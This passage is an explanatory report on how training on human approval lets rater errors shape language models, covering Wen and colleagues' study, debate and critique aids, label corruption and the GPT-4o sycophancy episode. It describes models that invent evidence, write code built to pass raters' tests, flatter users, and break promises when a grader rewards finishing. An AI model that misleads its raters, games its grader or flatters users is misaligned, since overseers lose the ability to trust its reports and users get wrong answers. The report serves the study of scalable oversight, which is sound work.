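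The evidence for a lasting shift is limited. Everyone worked with the AI in the middle stage, so we can't tell how their confidence would have changed with practice alone. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), in which people planned events with an AI's advice, found that any gain in confidence did not carry over to later tasks. In *Authorship Drift*, people became less confident in their own writing ability as they worked with a model. Seeing a percentage beside every prediction may affect people differently from reading a model's prose.

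### Why rewarding confidence can undo calibration

Suppose a model can word the same answer confidently or with a hedge, and training favours whichever wording raters accept more often. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Raters accept a confidently worded answer with probability C_r if it is right and C_w if it is wrong. For a hedged answer, the probabilities are H_r and H_w. Training favours confident wording when

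p·C_r + (1 − p)·C_w > p·H_r + (1 − p)·H_w

If raters accept confident wording more often than hedged wording, whether the answer is right or wrong, then sounding sure wins more approval however likely the answer is to be right. Say they accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the wording is confident, but 85% and 40% when it is hedged. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then wins approval 71% of the time if the model sounds sure and 54% if it hedges. Training on these approvals therefore favours sounding sure about everything, and raters can no longer use the wording to judge whether an answer is right. A model that always states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.25, even if its internal probabilities are still accurate.

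If raters instead accept only 10% of confidently worded wrong answers and the other figures stay the same, confident wording helps the model only when p is above 75%. But Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters miss more errors when the tone is assertive. In line with this, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models state higher confidence after preference training than before it.

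Raters' preferences may be only one cause of overconfident wording. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model may also sound too sure because, after giving an answer, it produces text that fits it.

Teaching a model to hedge won't solve the problem if raters mark hedged answers down, because they would reject more correct answers and the next round of training would discourage hedging. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human judgments used for preference training. Reward models can have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, and all five scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging every answer wouldn't help either, because raters still couldn't tell the doubtful answers from the rest.

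A developer could instead ask raters to judge an answer's accuracy separately from its overall quality. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who had to check for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. But an assertive tone distorted the error checks too, so people with the correct answer in front of them would still need to check some answers.

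## How training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

When developers train a model on raters' judgments, a wrong answer that raters accept earns the same reward as a right one, so training can favour confident wording and anything else that hides errors from raters. Raters may then accept more wrong answers even if they check just as carefully and trust the model no more than before.

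### Three kinds of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct. The human reward depends on whether a rater with limited time accepts it. The proxy reward is an automatic estimate of the human reward, usually from a reward model. Developers train on the proxy because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

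Sometimes a model earns a high proxy reward with outputs that people can easily see are bad. In an older case that Wen and colleagues cite, a model trained on an automatic score wrote barely readable summaries. But a reward model that imitates raters may share their blind spots, and the raters would also miss an answer that exploits those.

The researchers chose two tasks for which they could compute the true reward. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, and problems had about 34 tests on average.

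The researchers trained models in three set-ups, two for the passage questions and one for the programs. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward was a proxy for raters' verdicts. It depended on passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. This proxy correlated with raters' verdicts almost as closely (r = 0.59) as raters' verdicts did with each other (r = 0.63).

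### What raters accepted

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers about passages. They could read the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned between $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict and $9 for a fully confident correct one. The researchers had already dismissed recruits who were careless or inaccurate, including some who accepted any argument the model produced.

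For 250 questions per task, raters judged outputs from before and after training. They never saw the same question twice and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

| Set-up | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
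| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any set-up, but training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The over-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise does not come from a shift towards harder questions.

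The model's reputation cannot explain the rise either, because raters did not know which version they were judging. The outputs had changed, so this was not trust drift.

The raters also seem to have lost sensitivity rather than become more lenient. Lenient raters would have rejected fewer correct answers. Each additional wrong answer that raters accept adds one to both approvals and mistaken verdicts, while each additional correct answer that they reject adds a mistaken verdict and removes an approval. If correctness did not change at all, then

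change in correct answers rejected = (change in mistaken verdicts − change in approval) / 2

As a share of all outputs, wrongful rejections therefore rose by about 5 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, fell by about 1 point with the general one, and stayed the same for programs. These are rough estimates, partly because the researchers counted an unsure rater as rejecting the answer.

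Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049). Raters did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on passages before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

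Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the proxy rewards. The problem therefore seems to come from the proxy rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the answers misled people

Both versions of the passage model invented evidence. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters noticed, but after training it was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics about the economics of scientific publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

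The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked them up would find them. Its arguments were more consistent too. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. The trained model's reasoning errors were often subtle confusions about cause and effect.

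Faulty programs became better at passing the tests that raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet often failed a rater's first test.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (small named units that divide a program into steps). Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Raters also tended to look first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

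### Removing errors or disguising them

Over-acceptance can also rise because a model has improved. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones, and a rater accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones. The rater then accepts 40 of the 100 wrong answers, as in the first section's example. The table compares training that corrects 40 of the obvious errors with training that only disguises them.

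| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | 40 errors corrected | 40 errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 36 | 64 |
| Over-acceptance rate | 40% | 60% | 64% |

The over-acceptance rate rises by at least 20 points in both cases, although the rater has not changed. But the number of wrong answers approved falls slightly when training corrects errors and rises by 60% when training disguises them. Wen and colleagues' results look like the last column, because correctness hardly changed. Whether ordinary preference training would give the same result is in dispute.

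### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it never gave the reward models the passages and gave the model in training only about the first 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 89% as lacking enough information to settle the question.

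Under these conditions the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so sounding plausible was almost the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. As in the original training, the proxy reward rose while correctness declined.

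They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering, with a revised prompt for the reward model. This time, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, correctness stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell.

Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from the original team, which says it withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The team adds that popular training software often shortens long inputs. Imitating such people is reasonable, since many raters do work that way. But a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

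The critique mostly doesn't affect the findings about people, because the raters had the whole passage and still accepted more of the wrong answers. But it does undermine the claim that standard training produced those answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their model's remaining errors had also become more convincing. If raters accepted 70% of those errors, about 20 in every 100 answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 24 before training. The over-acceptance rate would then have risen even though raters approved fewer wrong answers.

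This criticism applies less to the programming result. The training cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

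All three set-ups used models from 2023 with only about 7 billion parameters, which were far weaker than current ones. Wen and colleagues report a single training run for each set-up, and another run might have turned out differently. They also trained each model for only one round, so the results do not show whether over-acceptance would keep rising as raters' verdicts fed into further rounds.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

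An earlier experiment seemed to show that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a short story of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

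| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The study was small, with five people working on each of two sets of questions. The researchers left out the best performer from each group because both scored higher alone than the model did. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which raters seldom do. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their actual accuracy, and they sometimes accepted confidently worded false claims.

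Participants credited their success to careful questioning, such as asking the model for facts before asking for its answer, or restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

To test this, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original conversations. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, but it gives no sign that long questioning helped.

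A rough calculation supports their explanation. If people know a share k of the answers and accept the model's answer on the rest, and the model is right on a share r of those, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)·r

People who knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57.2%, which is what the participants scored alone. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, they would score 75.6%. Participants actually scored 75.4% with the model. The close match is partly luck, since people can't always tell whether they know an answer, and the model may have been weaker on the questions they found hard. But participants could have reached about this score without any skill in judging the model's arguments.

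The benefit of this strategy, k·(1 − r), shrinks as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy with the strategy | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points |
| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points |
| 98% | 98.9% | 0.9 points |

The table assumes that the model is as likely to fail on questions people can answer as on those they can't, so people catch 43% of the errors in every row. But a better model will probably stop making the mistakes that ordinary people can correct. If all its remaining errors concern things its raters don't know, raters using this strategy will catch none of them.

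The strategy cannot explain the results on the story questions, because nobody knew the story in advance. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them. Their accuracy was about 10 points higher than the model's best, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and success. Checking a model against a source therefore seems to work when the source is available and easy to search.

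### Giving people more time

Wen and colleagues' raters worked under short time limits, so more time might have helped them. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people had longer to judge answers on subjects they knew little about: surgery or medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly in both studies.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They first answered on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, spending about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75% (p = 0.007).

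Each participant had exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. The other 62% or so went along with the model's wrong answer. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The 72 successes overstate participants' skill, because in 20 of those conversations the model argued for the right answer after all. In only 40 did participants draw out contradictions or piece together the right answer from what the model told them.

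The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each judge GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read the AI's answer and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right.

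Participants who received no further help were right 74% of the time, about as often as the AI. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence grew less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Many participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One who could not resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

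Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, though two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers made good researchers less accurate. But the answers did not clearly help the average participant, and extra time did not make people reliable at catching the AI's mistakes.

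### Arguments for both answers

Confirmation bias may be weaker when people also see the case against the model's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants read a model-written argument for each option before starting their conversation.

These participants moved less towards the model's answer. They were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001) and not clearly less accurate when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the planned tests showed no reliable benefit, and neither group was more accurate than the model. The result for wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

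Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a fuller version of this idea. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers over several turns, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge picks the winner. The researchers compared this with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which is right half the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. A program marked which of the models' quotations really appeared in the story.

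With a single adviser who is right half the time, a judge's accuracy depends equally on the two error rates:

accuracy = 1 − (over-acceptance + under-acceptance) / 2

A judge who always agrees with an adviser accepts every answer, right or wrong, and so scores 50% when half the answers are wrong. Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge then agreed with the advisers more often and became less accurate, because the selection helped wrong answers more than right ones. The researchers suspect that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers, which leaves more room for improvement on wrong ones. However, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with people.

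In debates, the same judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. When a developer kept only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

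These figures make debate look more useful than it would be with a strong model. A real model is usually right far more than half the time, and a rater who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would beat the debate judges' 88% accuracy. If those judges have the same error rate on correct and incorrect answers, they would catch about 18 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time, but they would also reject about 118 correct answers. Debate would then be better for choosing which answers to send to an expert than for deciding which to accept.

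Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which a method of this kind helped human judges more than reading a leading model's preferred answer. They also describe a study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak language models as judges. Debate improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model was wrong but lowered it when that model was right, with no consistent gain overall.

Khan and colleagues' results also depend on the program that checked quotations. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have known. Wen and colleagues' passage model misled its raters partly by inventing quotations, so the same program would have exposed some of its errors, but not real quotations taken out of context.

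### Critiques and other aids

Developers can also have a model write a critique that points out an answer's flaws. Critiques can draw attention to errors that raters would have missed, but they can also describe errors that do not exist. These false critiques matter more as the answering model improves. For example, a critic might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the answering model is right 90% of the time, the critic would flag roughly as many correct answers as wrong ones. If the model is right 98% of the time, the critic would flag about six times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

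Raters would still have to decide which criticisms were sound. If developers trained the critic on raters' approval, it could learn to make false criticisms convincing, just as other models can learn to defend wrong answers. Wen and colleagues write that most studies of such aids, except Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques, have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Recchia and colleagues tested a related aid in their second study. Half the participants received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the other questions took time that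 participants could have spent on their own research.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of helping people judge its answers. A probe is a small program meant to detect wrong outputs from that activity. Wen and colleagues tried one on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and the probe detected the bad outputs almost perfectly. But it did little better than guessing on their own models, which nobody had deliberately trained to mislead.

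## How rater errors enter the next model in preference training

A reward model learns from raters' mistakes as well as from their good choices. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but when many raters miss the same error, the reward model learns to favour answers that contain it.

### From choices to rewards

Many reward models, including those behind Meta's chat models, use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

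P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If answer A beats answer B in 80% of comparisons, A's reward is higher by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. In practice, developers train a neural network to score any answer, adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under its scores. Training on each choice raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score.

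Suppose raters sometimes pick the wrong answer by accident, with a probability ε that has nothing to do with what the answers say. A's share of wins becomes

observed share = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

With P = 80% and ε = 20%, A wins 68% of comparisons and its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A still has the higher reward, as it would for any ε below 50%, and more labels make the ranking more certain.

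*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) supports this with an experiment that replaced some of the labels in a preference dataset with random ones. It tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three-quarters. It fell close to chance (0.532) only when every label was random. About half of the random labels would have been correct by chance, so fewer labels were wrong than were replaced.

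### When raters miss the same error

Suppose a plain correct answer meets a persuasive wrong one. The numbers in this example are this report's own. Each rater spots the error with probability q and then chooses the correct answer. Raters who don't spot it choose the persuasive answer 80% of the time, so the wrong answer wins a share

0.8 · (1 − q)

It wins 32% of comparisons at q = 0.6 and 56% at q = 0.3. When q is below 0.375, it wins more than half, so the majority label is wrong and collecting more labels reinforces the error.

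| Labels per pair | Chance of a wrong majority, q = 0.6 | Chance of a wrong majority, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% |
| 3 | 24% | 59% |
| 9 | 13% | 64% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 89% |

Few developers would pay for 101 labels on one pair, but a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs. If raters see thousands of pairs in which one answer is fluent but made up and the other is dull but true, and q is 0.3 for every pair, the reward model will reliably score the fluent, made-up answers higher.

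*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind standard preference training. One is that combining the verdicts of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. In the example, that assumption holds at q = 0.6 and fails at q = 0.3. A developer who measured only how much raters disagreed would find slightly more disagreement at q = 0.3 but could not tell that the majority had switched sides.

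Several mechanisms from earlier sections could lower q. Raters who come to trust a model may check its answers less, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make errors harder to see. The reward model receives the same labels whichever of these is the cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in raters' state as another systematic bias that a reward model can learn. Trust drift would be such a shift if it affected many raters at once.

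When a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one and chooses the wrong one, the mistake is both a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful rejection. In pipelines that accept or reject single answers, wrongful rejection slows early learning and lowers the model's final performance, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic verifiers. Models also learn to avoid whatever triggers rejection. One began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

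A consistent error does less harm if the model can't exploit it. In one case the review describes, faulty tests for programming problems gave models extra reward during training but did not change their accuracy on new problems.

### What happens over several rounds

Once the reward model favours a kind of mistake, further training makes that mistake more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training changes the probability of each answer according to

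new probability ∝ old probability · e^(β·r)

Here β is the optimisation strength. Sycophancy rises when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β·r) than corrections. When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward. Training has little sycophancy to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

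We can also use the formula to extend the example above over several rounds. Suppose the raters never change, and 80% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain an obvious error (q = 0.6) and 10% a subtle one (q = 0.3). Each round, the raters compare the latest model's answers, the developer fits a new reward model, and training applies the formula with β = 1 to the previous round's model.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
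|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Obvious errors | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Subtle errors | 10% | 13% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Share of errors a rater would spot | 45% | 38% | 34% | 31% | 30% |

The model improves at first because obvious errors disappear faster than subtle ones spread. It then gets worse, even though the reward for its answers keeps rising. New labels don't help because they contain the same mistake as the old ones.

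Real training would rarely go this badly. Models become more accurate for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences, and many errors don't make an answer more persuasive. Raters might also learn to recognise a subtle error as it becomes common, particularly if someone tells them about it.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias. Rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they changed behaviour in every configuration. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, set just high enough to keep sycophancy from rising. This approach only helps with faults that developers have already identified and can detect.

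### What multi-round programmes report

Developers collect new labels each round mainly to keep the reward model accurate on the latest model's outputs. They have published descriptions of how the rating task changes from round to round, but their figures for each round mostly cover reward models and the strength of raters' preferences, not how often raters agree.

Anthropic described an early version of the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Over about five weeks, the team updated its models roughly weekly and added comparisons of the updated models' replies to the older data. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the original model, 70% for replies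 that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for replies from the updated models.

The team took this decline as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. Less careful raters would have produced a similar decline. The group of raters also changed as the team kept recruiting, and the team thought rater quality had probably improved.

Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers made the same choice about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is the only agreement figure in Anthropic's account, and it isn't broken down by round. The team told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A test written by the researchers compared two replies about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other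 was a polished explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward model scored the second much higher. That reply was unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so rater errors may not have caused the high score.

Anthropic also compared models trained on equal amounts of data, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data included newer rounds. This shows that the loop increased approval. The table above also implies that approval would rise, at least for a while.

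*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, covers about 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Raters marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Over the batches, the share marked negligibly better/unsure rose sharply, and strong preferences became rarer. Meta attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers.

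Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% when they were unsure. Raters also agreed with each other more when the two answers were clearly different. Agreement therefore probably fell as pairs of similar answers became more common, even if raters were as careful as before. Over time, Meta also hired more raters and asked them to write harder prompts, so the batches differ in at least three ways.

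Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between two answers' scores when the rater had expressed a strong preference, so a confident mistake counted for more than a hesitant one. In the safety data, raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and Meta discarded every comparison in which a rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. This removed mistakes that contradicted the rater's own labels, but not those where the rater had wrongly labelled an unsafe answer as safe. In 35% of the remaining safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe.

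Meta's next model family went through six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Raters again got harder prompts as the model improved. Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data collected so far, so a rater's mistake in the first round could still influence the sixth. For direct preference optimization, Meta used only the latest batches.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, notes that Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward models. This would discard many of the comparisons that raters are unsure about, but would keep pairs where one answer is true and plainly worded and the other is false but persuasive, because those answers look quite different.

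In the more recent programme at Meta that Nie and colleagues describe, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over successive models. Violations are easier to miss when they are rarer, so if human raters produced these figures, the true improvement may be smaller. The team also filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji. This stops the reward model from learning to reward those features, but a developer can do it only for features it has thought of.

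### Corrupting the labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much of a reward model's training data can be mislabelled before anyone would notice. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's published preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs.

Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. For the larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, hardly changed, falling by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

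Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest gap in score or on those with the narrowest. The small model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs when the widest-gap labels were swapped and on 40% when the narrowest-gap labels were swapped. The second figure is almost as high as the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were swapped at random. In *Llama 2*'s data, such close pairs became more common from batch to batch. Their labels may therefore need more checking in later rounds, when checking them is hardest.

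To test the effect on outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then scored the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, but the corrupted reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers available. Its scores also depended more on answer length, so even labels that were pure noise led it to favour some answers over others.

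Developers could detect corruption at these levels by comparing several reward models or by keeping a set of labels known to be clean. Wu says few do, and cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Researchers found the bug months after release, and only by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Wu also tested whether raters would notice if a label no longer matched their choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Raters missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so this was partly a test of memory. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to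 justify their choices afterwards will catch few mistakes.

### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

The effects of training on a bias that raters share became widely visible in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

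OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which in effect made users raters in the accept-or-reject format. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It did not isolate the new reward's contribution.

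OpenAI's own checks also missed the problem. Its automatic tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model, but a trial that measures approval can't reveal a fault that users like. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block a release over such concerns even when trial results look good.

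### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can learn a specific mistake when raters prefer answers that contain it during training. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. It could then exploit weaknesses in the grading that never came up in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of the model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave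 both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents said about the grader. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, behaviour changed relatively little during training. The method also gave the right answer for three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership.

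These results come from coding tasks with automatic graders, and OpenAI's released models also receive safety training. The researchers suggest that a model trained on human preferences may attend to graders mainly in conversation. If so, checking that raters judged the training examples correctly would not be enough, because the model could behave differently wherever it had learned that raters were easier to please.

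### Modelling what raters believe and can see

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the quality of the answers and random error. If the choice also depends on what the rater believes about the model, a developer can try to include those beliefs in the formula.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study how raters' beliefs about an agent's ability affect their preferences when the agent acts in several steps. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge. A rater who trusts the car too little will teach a car that drives well to take the longer road unnecessarily.

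The researchers keep the form of the Bradley–Terry formula but change what it compares:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(V_A − V_B)))

V_A is the value of the actions in A if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects, and α reflects how consistently raters choose. The best belief for a rater to hold is not that the agent is perfect, but roughly how well it will perform after training. For a simple case with noiseless choices and one mistaken belief, the researchers prove that the loss in the agent's performance is at most

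δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the size of the mistake and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times δ. In a study with people, telling participants different things about an agent's ability changed their choices. Trust can therefore alter a label even when the rater has overlooked nothing.

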